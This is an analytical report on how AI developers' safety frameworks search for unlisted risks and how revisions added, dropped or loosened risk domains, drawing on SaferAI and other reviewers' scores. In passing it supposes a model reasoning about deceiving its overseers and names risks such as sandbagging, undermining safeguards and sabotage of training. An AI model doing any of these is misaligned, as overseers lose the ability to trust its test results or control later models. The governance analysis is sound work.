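SaferAI's July 2025 grading sheet for the Future of Life Institute divides the search into five parts. The table shows how much each part counts towards the score for unknown risks, and how five developers did.

| What SaferAI looked for | Share of this score | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal method, with enough resources, time and access to the model | 49% | 0% | 0% |
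| Internal staff with the expertise to recognise hazards | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| Outsiders with the expertise to recognise hazards | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Enough resources, time and access for those outsiders | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| A promise not to interfere with the outsiders' findings | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Internal staff and outsiders would both search for unlisted risks before the developer releases a frontier model. In the later study, Stelling and colleagues also wanted developers to explain in each framework what expertise the searchers need, how much time and access they get, and why these are adequate. Access matters because a tester who sees only the public version, which refuses dangerous requests, may learn little about what a stolen copy could do.

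Anyone who finds a new risk needs somewhere to record it. Other industries use a risk register, a running list of every risk an organisation has identified. *Open Problems* recommends that the register also show how people found each risk, what they assumed and how the entry has changed. In SaferAI's version, each entry also has a person responsible for it and a plan of action.

The developer then has to turn the entry into a threat model. Stelling and colleagues want any new finding to trigger further risk modelling, which may mean revising several existing risk models at once. For example, if testers found an AI model reasoning about how deceiving its overseers would help it reach a goal, the developer could no longer assume that its results on other tests were accurate. The developer can use the threat model to design a test, set a threshold and decide which safeguards the threshold requires.

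OpenAI went through part of this sequence when it turned the Hugging Face incident into decoy tests for Astra. Cyberattacks were already on its list, so it already had a threshold for them. Something unexpected in a domain without a threshold would have needed much more work.

### How the twelve frameworks scored

Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on searching for unlisted risks before release. OpenAI's was among them, even though SaferAI had given the same version 3% in July. The table shows Stelling and colleagues' scores for that search and for two criteria that apply after release.

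| Developer | Search before release | Search after release | Feeding new risks back into risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Cohere | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| The other seven | 0% | 0–10% | 0–10% |

Only Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA received any credit for searching for new risks before release, and they received it for passing remarks. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the three described a process for finding such risks.

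NVIDIA arguably deserved more credit. It interviews its engineers about early warning signs of risk, and xAI said it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. SaferAI credited both practices under risk culture. They could also contribute to a search for unlisted risks, because staff who work with a model every day are well placed to notice something odd about it. However, neither company said how it would follow up on what it heard.

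After release, Meta did best by a wide margin. It described workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new ways of reaching known ones, and promised to design tests for whatever they found. It also allowed for adding new risk domains.

Meta would run an exercise to search for unlisted dangers when it found that a model could "enable the end-to-end execution of a threat scenario". Stelling and colleagues object that this high bar could miss harmful abilities at lower levels. The trigger was also circular, because it relied on scenarios Meta had already written, so a model that was dangerous only in some unlisted way would never have set it off. Meta also planned periodic exercises, which could have caught such a model, but it did not say how often it would hold them.

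Cohere's 50% is harder to understand. Cohere promised "continuous monitoring" to identify risks, but mostly meant security vulnerabilities, and it had no way to update its plans when it found a new kind of risk. In their discussion, Stelling and colleagues write that only Meta commits to scanning for new risks after release, which is hard to reconcile with giving Cohere the same score as Meta.

### OpenAI's missing workstream

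OpenAI once had the kind of commitment SaferAI was looking for. In December 2023, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* acknowledged that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk", or "unknown unknowns". OpenAI planned to "go deep" on its tracked categories while using this workstream and wider monitoring to look for other risks.

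Stelling and colleagues note that the current framework has no such workstream. The 2023 promise fell short of their standards because it named a workstream without setting out a method, staff, hours or access to models. But it made somebody responsible for looking for unlisted risks and gave outsiders a commitment to ask about.

OpenAI introduced the Research Categories when it revised the framework in April 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, presented them as a way to keep up with emerging capabilities. They are useful for a risk that OpenAI has noticed but can't yet measure. However, they are another list, and they don't show how OpenAI would find the next risk.

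### Methods for finding unlisted risks

The most direct method is open-ended red-teaming, as in a 2022 Anthropic paper by Ganguli and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that workable methods exist, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The models of 2022 mostly produced text, so a tester could read everything a model did. An agent that works alone for a day with a dozen tools produces far more than anyone can read.

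Other industries have more structured techniques, which Koessler and Schuett reviewed for AI companies in 2023. *Open Problems* describes several:

- **Hazard identification (HAZID)** is a structured brainstorm early in a project about what could cause harm and what might set it off.
- **Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP)** apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system, to find ways it could depart from its intended design.
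- **The structured what-if technique (SWIFT)** combines guidewords with "what if" questions.
- **Fishbone analysis** starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes.
- **Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** takes a system apart and asks how each element could fail.

To see how HAZOP might find a new risk, suppose a developer plans to release an agent that can move people's savings between banks. The agent is meant to move money when this benefits the customer. A team applies the guidewords to different features of the agent and writes down what could happen as a result.

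| Guideword and feature | Departure from the design | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No customer approval | The agent moves money without asking | Losses for individual customers |
| Less information | The agent relies on one unconfirmed report | Bad decisions, some of them costly |
| More agents acting at once | A million agents react to the same report within minutes | A run on a healthy bank |

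Ordinary product testing would probably catch the first two problems, but it could miss the bank run because every agent could be doing a reasonable job for its own customer. The run needs no hacker, weapon or misaligned model, so it fits none of SaferAI's four domains.

The team could then write a threat model in which a false report about a bank spreads online and a million agents read it. Because the agents are copies of one model, they tend to judge the report the same way, and their withdrawals drain the bank's cash before anyone can correct it. To test this, the developer could give thousands of copies different customers' details, show them all the same doubtful report and count how many move the money within an hour. It might set the threshold at the share of withdrawals that a typical bank could not survive. If the test result exceeded that threshold, the agent would have to wait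 a day before making large transfers.

The example is easy because the agent has only one job. HAZOP depends on an intended design, but a general-purpose model can have thousands of uses. *Open Problems* warns that the complexity and generality of frontier models strain methods engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems. According to the same paper, Koessler and Schuett thought fishbone analysis useful when a lot is uncertain, but poorly suited to effects that reinforce one another, such as competition between companies.

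Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a newer method in 2025, which *Open Problems* calls aspect-oriented hazard analysis. It starts from the features of an AI system, including its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, and traces how each could lead to harm. A team could use it before deciding what product to build. For example, the ability to move money for many people at once would be worth investigating even if no one planned to build a banking agent. However, the catalogue of features may itself have gaps. Koessler and Schuett similarly warned that risk taxonomies can create a misleading sense of completeness.

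Developers can also learn from public records such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. But *Open Problems* cautions that many such databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted publicity over those most likely or severe. Because these databases record past incidents, they can help a company avoid repeating another's accident but are little help in anticipating new kinds of accident.

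### The EU's duty to look further

The EU's code of practice makes part of this demand an obligation. Signatories must assess the four risks the code names and consider what other systemic risks their models could pose. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, shows how a developer might do this.

In the template's first stage, the developer reviews possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It draws on information that does not depend on its model, on what it has learned from monitoring and serious incidents, and on material from regulators and research institutes. In the second stage, it chooses which of these risks to analyse. It always includes the code's four, and picks others according to whether they arise from its models' advanced capabilities and could have a significant effect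 at scale. Under the August 2025 version, it also considers how quickly a harm would develop, whether people could remedy it and whether it could cascade.

The bank run would score highly on these criteria because it is fast, cascades and grows with the number of users. The developer would then have to define risk tiers for bank runs and the safeguards needed at each tier, as it would for cyberattacks.

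Two other details in the template address weaknesses that reviewers found in real frameworks. In the August version, the developer promises to publish the risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding each one, which would largely meet SaferAI's complaint about unexplained exclusions. In the November version, the developer runs lighter tests whenever effective computing power doubles, before it gives a model new tools, and when a model shows new capabilities on benchmarks. A change in what the model can do would therefore prompt new testing even if the model had not crossed an existing threshold.

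The first stage is weaker than what SaferAI wants, though. It is mostly a review of existing information, with no specified team or minimum time. The August template separately calls for open-ended testing to discover "unexpected behaviors and properties", which is closer to SaferAI's demand. METR says it doesn't believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

Seven of the developers SaferAI scored have signed the code, and none of them scored above 10% for searching for unlisted risks before release. Some may describe their searches in compliance documents that SaferAI did not grade.

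### Whether the 2026 frameworks include a search

Meta, which has not signed the code, now has the clearest public commitment to search for unlisted risks among the leading developers whose 2026 documents describe how they identify risks. Its Advanced AI Scaling Framework keeps the workshops but lowers the threshold for holding them, so Meta runs an exercise when a model is likely to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. More importantly, Meta says it also runs exercises in advance to work out whether models with new capabilities "may pose novel risks". This removes much of the circularity in the 2025 version, because a new capability can now prompt a search even if it is unrelated to the old scenarios.

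Meta also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones and tracks whether it performs as expected. An unexpectedly good result could be an early sign that the list of risks needs to be reviewed. If a workshop identifies an outcome that Meta can't yet measure, Meta can add that outcome to the framework's category for further research.

Meta's commitment still omits most of what SaferAI asks for on time and expertise. The format of the exercises "may vary", Meta gives no schedule, and outside experts take part "where relevant". The workshops also cover only catastrophic outcomes, so they would probably miss a harm that builds up slowly.

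The evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic search for new risks is weaker. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as covering areas "including" the code's four named risks, along with incident response, advice from outside experts and updates to the framework. The last three could bring a new risk to the company's attention, but mostly after somebody else had noticed it. Anthropic says its policy establishes how it identifies risks. Its first risk report under version 3 of the policy concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and explains that choice. Anthropic could have chosen this short list after a broad search, but a report on the chosen risks is unlikely to show what else the company considered.

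### Objections to the demand

A search for unknown risks has no clear stopping point, because a team that finds nothing in one month might find something in the next. Searching also takes time away from testing the risks developers already list, and they still haven't run some of the best available tests for those. SaferAI asks developers to choose how much to search and justify their choice, rather than setting an amount itself. This is reasonable because a company can set a limit without claiming that its search was complete.

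A thorough search would also produce far more candidates than anyone could test. The developer would then filter them using its conditions for including a risk, such as OpenAI's rule that a risk must be measurable. If developers don't publish the risks they considered and rejected, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a framework was based on a search.

Auditors would have trouble judging the quality of a search. They can check that a team met, what access it had and how long it worked, but a careful team and a careless one may both report that they found nothing. An auditor could hide a harmful behavior in a copy of the model and see whether the team discovers it, which would test the team's skill but not its ability to imagine a harm like the bank run. Outside searchers who are free to publish would help more, but Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks 0% on promising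 not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

Developers can also reply that they already do this work. The Frontier Model Forum says that most frameworks describe structured exercises to identify extreme risks proactively. These exercises are threat modelling, the study of how various attackers might use a model. Threat modelling can uncover new routes to harm, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that involves no attacker. Stelling and colleagues accept that companies may do more than they publish, so a score of 0% shows only that a framework contains no commitment to search, and the company may well be searching anyway.

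An unpublished search for unlisted risks is better than none, but a company can end it without telling anyone. In 2023, OpenAI promised to search for such risks. When it later removed the promise from its framework, outsiders could not tell whether it had also stopped searching.

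## Risks added and dropped when frameworks are revised

Developers can replace their frameworks at any time, and a reader who sees only the newest version can't tell which risks an older one covered. For example, OpenAI once promised to search for risks its framework didn't list, and outsiders know this because copies of the 2023 version survive.

### How watchdogs track revisions

The work starts with saving a copy of every version, because developers sometimes edit an existing page instead of publishing a new one. In April 2026, for example, Google DeepMind announced version 3.1 of its framework by adding a few paragraphs to the September 2025 post in which Flynn and colleagues had introduced version 3.0. The tracker then compares the old and new texts and sorts the changes:

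- **Added:** the framework covers a risk that it didn't cover before.
- **Dropped:** the framework no longer covers the risk.
- **Renamed:** much the same risk has a new label.
- **Moved to a weaker tier:** the framework still names the risk, but the developer promises to do less about it.
- **Loosened:** the risk keeps its place, but its threshold or safeguards become vaguer or easier to satisfy.

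Finally, the tracker looks for the developer's reason for each change.

Keyword searches can be misleading about which risks a revised framework covers. The word "persuasion" still appears in OpenAI's current framework, in the paragraph explaining why the company stopped tracking it. A search for that word would also miss parts of the old category that survive under other names. In 2023, OpenAI counted tests for deception and social engineering as part of its persuasion category. Since 2025, it has placed deception under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under "long-range autonomy", both lower-tier Research Categories.

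SaferAI has made the most detailed comparisons of old and new versions. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI were scoring them, so the researchers could quote the old and new wording side by side and note which scores fell as a result. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. METR's index of frameworks lists when each was published and last updated, but not what changed.

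Other comparisons are one-off efforts by journalists or researchers. For example, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, analysed version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework.

Some of this monitoring has stopped. Stein-Perlman announced that he was no longer maintaining AI Lab Watch as of September 2025, though he might return to it or hand it to someone else. One of the last newsletters in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing is titled "xAI's new safety framework is dreadful". METR's index and SaferAI's ratings show the clearest signs of recent activity, in November and July 2026 respectively. The Midas Project was still running Watchtower after the first laws on frameworks had passed.

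Software could archive the frameworks. Open Terms Archive has saved the policies of 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. It collects terms of use rather than safety frameworks, but the same method would work for both. People would still have to judge whether a change in wording weakened a promise.

### Changes in risk domains since February 2025

The table covers the five leading developers that have frameworks. The last column concerns reasons for removing or weakening something, because developers usually explain additions.

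| Date | Framework | Added | Dropped, moved or loosened | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Misalignment | Autonomy dropped | The misalignment section covers most of the risk |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as Research Categories | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to the lower tier | Given for each, briefly for persuasion |
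| August 2025 | xAI, first final version | No new domain | Several promises loosened | None found by SaferAI |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Harmful manipulation | Thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI research loosened | To focus on the most critical threats |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | High-stakes sabotage | Nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations dropped | None in the policy |
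| 8 April 2026 | Meta 2 | Loss of control; nuclear and radiological weapons as an emerging area | No domain dropped | Not needed |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Tracked capability levels in some domains | Misalignment and AI research merged | Not a clear loss |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | Harmful manipulation and loss of control, in a separate document | Nothing | Not needed |

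Anthropic has issued four more versions of its framework since February 2026, but its thresholds still cover the same subjects as in version 3.0. OpenAI's main framework has stayed the same for longer than the company expected. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. When its model Astra reached one, OpenAI had not yet published the revision it promised in August 2026.

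Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its main policy in February 2026. Within seven weeks, in April, Meta added them to its framework as a subject for further research. Neither change followed an obvious shift in the danger, so a risk's place in a framework probably depends a good deal on how the company chooses to organise the document.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. It reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes people a lot of work, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore defined the risk by the kind of human persuasion a model could match:

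| Level | What the model can match or do | Danger OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an average person | Help for biased journalism, campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | Someone able to change opinion across a whole country | Dramatic effects on elections |
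| Critical | Persuading almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Under its 2023 release rule, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High for persuasion after safeguards.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework removed the persuasion category and its levels. It also left persuasion out of the Research Categories, so OpenAI no longer promised to develop threat models or tests for it under the framework. OpenAI's promise to publish test results for each Tracked Category with each major release also stopped applying to persuasion.

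OpenAI's two main reasons were that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks don't meet the framework's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI's examples of work on systemic solutions included its role in C2PA, which develops ways to show where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California. Labels showing the origin of content can help someone who sees a fake video, but they are much less useful to someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot. OpenAI's 2023 levels explicitly included interactive persuasion.

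The argument about severity is stronger, but OpenAI had partly changed its definition of a catastrophe. In 2023, the term meant hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals". In 2025, OpenAI changed the threshold for harm to people to the death or grave injury of thousands. The same revision introduced OpenAI's five conditions for tracking a risk, which OpenAI said were partly inspired by Meta's framework. Meta's framework had no domain for manipulation, so OpenAI may have borrowed conditions that suited a narrower list of risks than its own.

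Only 16 months earlier, OpenAI had described extreme persuasion as a weapon for controlling countries, and it didn't explain whether it now thought such persuasion less likely, less harmful or just outside the document's scope. None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong about severity.

Critics quickly noticed that OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. thezvi called this the one big change that he was "definitely not okay with". He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was among the best things about the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy research leader at RAND Europe, a policy research institute. He thought that OpenAI was moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk and might now treat it as a wider social and regulatory issue. His reading fits OpenAI's own explanation. The practical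 difference is that no single company has a reason to hold back a model over a problem for society as a whole.

OpenAI said three measures would replace the category. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse such as influence operations. It said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect people's emotional well-being.

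These measures could stop much harm, and investigators can find tactics that a test before release would never reveal. But a ban on political manipulation doesn't cover using a model to talk an employee into revealing secrets, which the old Critical level included. More importantly, no level of persuasive ability now triggers a decision about release. OpenAI's own research could show that a new model is far more persuasive than the last, but the company hasn't promised to publish such a result or act on it.

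OpenAI named manipulation as a risk again in May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework. The section on risk tiers describes three tiers, with examples, for each of the other three risks. Under the manipulation heading it describes none, and OpenAI calls "this risk tier" subject to further research. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand.

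OpenAI dropped manipulation from its list of domains in 2025 and put it back in 2026, but did not set a level of ability at which it must act. Comparing only the lists would miss this.

### OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons

Nuclear and radiological weapons also lost their levels in April 2025, when OpenAI moved them to the Research Categories. This looks more considered than the removal of persuasion. OpenAI had already said in 2023 that its High level was especially worrying for biological and chemical weapons because their materials are easier to obtain. Its later explanation, that a bomb takes fissile material and classified expertise, expanded on that view.

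Anyone tracking which risks a framework covers has to check the thresholds as well as the category headings. OpenAI's 2026 compliance framework lists CBRN weapons as one category with three tiers, but the thresholds in the two upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI repeats its 2025 explanation and promises more work on threat models.

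### When the domain stays but the definition weakens

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, and the framework's SaferAI score for covering known risks tripled. Stelling and colleagues found that the same revision made the thresholds for three existing risk domains less precise.

| Domain | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Referred to "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | Refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" |
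| Cyberattacks | Two separate thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| AI research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |

To see the effect of the change for AI research, suppose that AI progress averaged 100 points a year from 2020 to 2024 and then rose to 160. A new model raises it to 200. That is twice the 2020–2024 rate, so the model meets the example in version 2.0. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind could use the same baseline and reach the same conclusion. It could also use the recent rate of 160. Progress would then be only 25% faster, and the company might reasonably say that this isn't substantial. An outsider couldn't show that either reading was wrong.

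Google DeepMind described the revision differently. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the strictest treatment. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can aim a threshold at worse outcomes and also make it harder to measure. A vaguer threshold isn't always weaker, since a cautious company could decide sooner that a model had crossed it, but outsiders would have to trust the company to be cautious.

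Version 3.1 may make up for some of this. Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels in April 2026 to help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks earlier, but they apply only in certain domains.

SaferAI also found that commitments related to the thresholds had become weaker. Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 allowed Google DeepMind to consider competitors' models when deciding whether the extra risk from a release was acceptable. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

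xAI's revision is a similar case without any change of domain. Its February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give approved outsiders fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI may notify them. Yet xAI's risk-identification score from SaferAI rose sharply, largely because of the new version's risk modelling. One revision can therefore improve a company's account of a risk while weakening what it promises to do about it.

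OpenAI's 2025 revision also lowered some thresholds and raised others for the risks it kept. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks is lower because a model once had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", and now it only has to do so in many well-protected critical systems. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI removed one criterion for Critical, which was that a model could help absolutely anyone make a known weapon. The threshold for AI research is much higher. The 2023 example of a Critical ability was finding and confirming one way to double computing efficiency without human help, while the 2025 version requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

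OpenAI also changed its testing rules. According to Fortune, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, which can bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss. The 2023 and 2025 versions of the framework largely support his claim. In 2023, OpenAI said its tests would include models fine-tuned for the risk in question. In 2025, it gave fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Such a change affects every risk domain on the framework's list, even though it doesn't add or remove any. Adler still said he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

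### Anthropic's version 3

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund compared the February 2026 policy with earlier versions. Anthropic added high-stakes sabotage, the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive systems could interfere with how Anthropic trains or deploys later models. It also divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons and all references to cyber operations from the policy.

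Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy for these removals. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided the risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic may instead have thought that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published two months earlier, already dealt with them.

Removing cyber operations from the framework was a smaller change than it appears, because Anthropic had never set a threshold for them. But Anthropic had promised to set thresholds in a later version, and version 3.0 contained neither those thresholds nor a reason for abandoning the plan. Opus 4.7's high scores on hacking tests make it harder to argue that cyber operations no longer needed attention, though they don't prove that a model could cause a catastrophe.

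Anthropic also combined two thresholds for automated AI research. The lower one was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The remaining one is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. This wording is more precise than Google DeepMind's because it includes both the baseline years and the speed-up. But Anthropic lost the earlier warning that the lower threshold gave, and dropped its commitment to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks at that point to acceptable levels. It now recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" instead.

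Anthropic added sabotage to the risks its framework covers, but it committed to less there than it did for chemical and biological weapons. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic promises to describe a model's abilities and the company's monitoring if the model reaches the sabotage threshold, and to maintain a defined set of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining at length why version 3 dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and cite this as evidence that developers can revise frameworks openly. Axios reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute nevertheless accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or abandoning such commitments. Stelling and colleagues' praise doesn't cover Anthropic's choice of risks, which the policy explains less openly than OpenAI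 explains its treatment of persuasion in one short paragraph.

### Telling learning from retreat

Developers should be able to remove risks from their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues accept that a developer may find that an early commitment was badly calibrated, or may simplify a public document while strengthening its internal work. A ban on removing risks would also discourage developers from adding risks they did not yet understand well.

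Loosening a commitment can make a company more honest. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so led to very costly safeguards. They were rather negative about version 3 at first, but came to think it was better to admit to real constraints than to leave in place promises the company wouldn't follow. They still worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent, which Anthropic had done.

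The best evidence that a developer has learned something when it revises its framework is a reason that is specific to the risk and open to dispute. OpenAI's explanation for nuclear weapons meets this standard, because a weapons expert could challenge its claims about materials and classified knowledge. OpenAI's explanation for persuasion is weaker, and Anthropic's policy gives no disputable reason for nuclear weapons or hacking.

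Where a developer moves a dropped risk also matters. OpenAI made self-replication a Research Category, from which it can return to the main list, but moved persuasion to several other policies that have no process for returning it.

Stelling and colleagues think unexplained changes deserve more attention when they come close to an important release, since a company may be removing a rule that was about to bind it. But timing is hard to interpret because companies release models so often that almost any revision will be close to a release. Someone tracking these changes would have to show that the new model would probably have crossed the old threshold, which usually requires test results that only the company has.

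SaferAI recommends that developers publish a change log with a reason for each change. OpenAI's 2025 framework already had a change log, which listed the removal of persuasion and the demotion of nuclear risks. OpenAI has since promised to publish a log, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update to its compliance framework.

A log's usefulness depends on how accurately and completely the developer describes the changes, though. Google DeepMind called its definitions sharper, but SaferAI found them less precise. OpenAI's 2025 log covered what the company considered "key changes". Developers could make the logs much easier to check by printing the old and new wording of every threshold they change, along with the reason. Outside reviewers could then spend more of their time judging the reasons instead of working out what had changed.

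## How far the reviews can be relied on

SaferAI criticises developers for changing their frameworks without explaining why. Its own scores have also changed without explanation, and they sometimes conflict with other reviewers' scores. The reviews are still useful, but readers should be careful about relying on any single score.

### Why reviewers rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently

Reviewers disagree on how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index also rated Google DeepMind higher, with an overall score of 2.01 against Meta's 1.32. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to SaferAI assessing only the frameworks, while the other two also count safety research and model reports.

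That is a plausible explanation for AI Lab Watch's wide gap, since Google DeepMind has a much longer record of safety research than Meta. It doesn't explain the Future of Life Institute's view, because the institute's panel also grades frameworks separately. In the Winter 2025 edition, the panel gave Google DeepMind 2.45 for its framework and Meta 1.62. The institute's evidence sheet from that November lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 1.1 of Meta's. SaferAI appears to have scored the same versions, and it used the same four headings, but it ranked the two companies in the opposite order.

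The reviewers partly disagreed about what the frameworks contain. According to the institute's sheet, Meta sets no standards for its safeguards to match its danger thresholds. But SaferAI gave Meta 75% for setting such standards for security, the same score as Google DeepMind, because Meta ties access to a model to how dangerous it is. SaferAI gave Meta only 10% for setting them for safeguards against misuse. The institute's summary is therefore fair about misuse but too harsh about security.

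SaferAI's results also depend on its decision to weight its four headings equally. Meta scored higher on three of them, by 27% to 21% on risk analysis and evaluation and by smaller margins on the other two. Google DeepMind scored higher on the fourth, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment had counted for 40% and the other headings for 20% each, Google DeepMind would have led overall by about 22% to 21%. With a gap this small, the two companies are best treated as tied.

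### Scores that moved when the framework did not

OpenAI's score for justifying its exclusions rose from 10% in July 2025 to 50% in the later study. This increase added 8 percentage points to OpenAI's risk identification score, bringing it to 32%. Without it, OpenAI would have scored 24% and finished behind Anthropic instead of first.

OpenAI had not changed its framework. Its last revision, reported in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), came in April, three months before the July ratings, and the institute's November sheet still listed that version.

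The rubric changed a little between July and the later study. Semafor reported 65 criteria in July, and the study also has 65, but the Future of Life Institute's July grading sheet splits risk identification into twelve criteria and the study splits it into nine. The criterion for exclusions kept the same weight, but its heading now requires developers to justify their exclusions "clearly", which should make a high score harder to get. The July sheet shows only the headings, so SaferAI may also have changed the checklist underneath.

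A change of judgement is therefore the most likely explanation, although the study's main text doesn't give one. Two other companies' scores support this.

| Developer | Justified exclusions, July 2025 → study | Risk modelling, July 2025 → study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% → 25% | 41% → 29% |
| Meta | 0% → 10% | 69% → 41% |
| OpenAI | 10% → 50% | 36% → 18% |

All three companies' scores rose on exclusions and fell on risk modelling. If the scoring had been merely inconsistent, some scores would probably have moved the other way, so it seems more likely that the scorers became more generous about exclusions and stricter about risk modelling. For example, OpenAI's score for publishing its risk models fell from 75% to 25% and Meta's fell from 90% to 50%, though the heading's wording was the same. Stelling and colleagues reviewed other companies' scores for consistency whenever one company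 revised its framework, and the standard may have shifted during those reviews.

Meta's case is less certain than the other two. The institute's sheet dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, while the policy archive AGORA dates the same version to February. If Meta edited the text in July, some of the change in its scores could reflect those edits.

The overall scores have been much steadier. TIME's report on SaferAI's earlier ratings, copied on the Longterm Wiki, gave these figures:

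| Developer | Earlier overall score | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

SaferAI ranked the companies in the same order in both rounds, so a reader can be fairly confident that it would again put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of the other three. Its scores for particular criteria are less reliable, and these matter most for judging which risks a framework covers. The overall results also stayed steady partly because large changes cancelled out.

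### The limits reviewers admit

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not match what a company does. A developer with strong internal practices can score badly because it writes little down, and one that breaks its promises can still score well. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised to share test results.

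The reviewers defend scoring the documents anyway, because their criteria cover practices they think companies should make public. They accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, and see this as part of being accountable. But California can now fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a low score could partly reflect legal caution.

The Future of Life Institute has a similar problem even though it uses a wider range of sources. It can't independently verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it.

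SaferAI also scores frameworks on whether they describe a process, regardless of the quality of that process. A company could earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also earn credit for promising an outside audit, then hire auditors who lacked expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues say their method cannot detect either problem.

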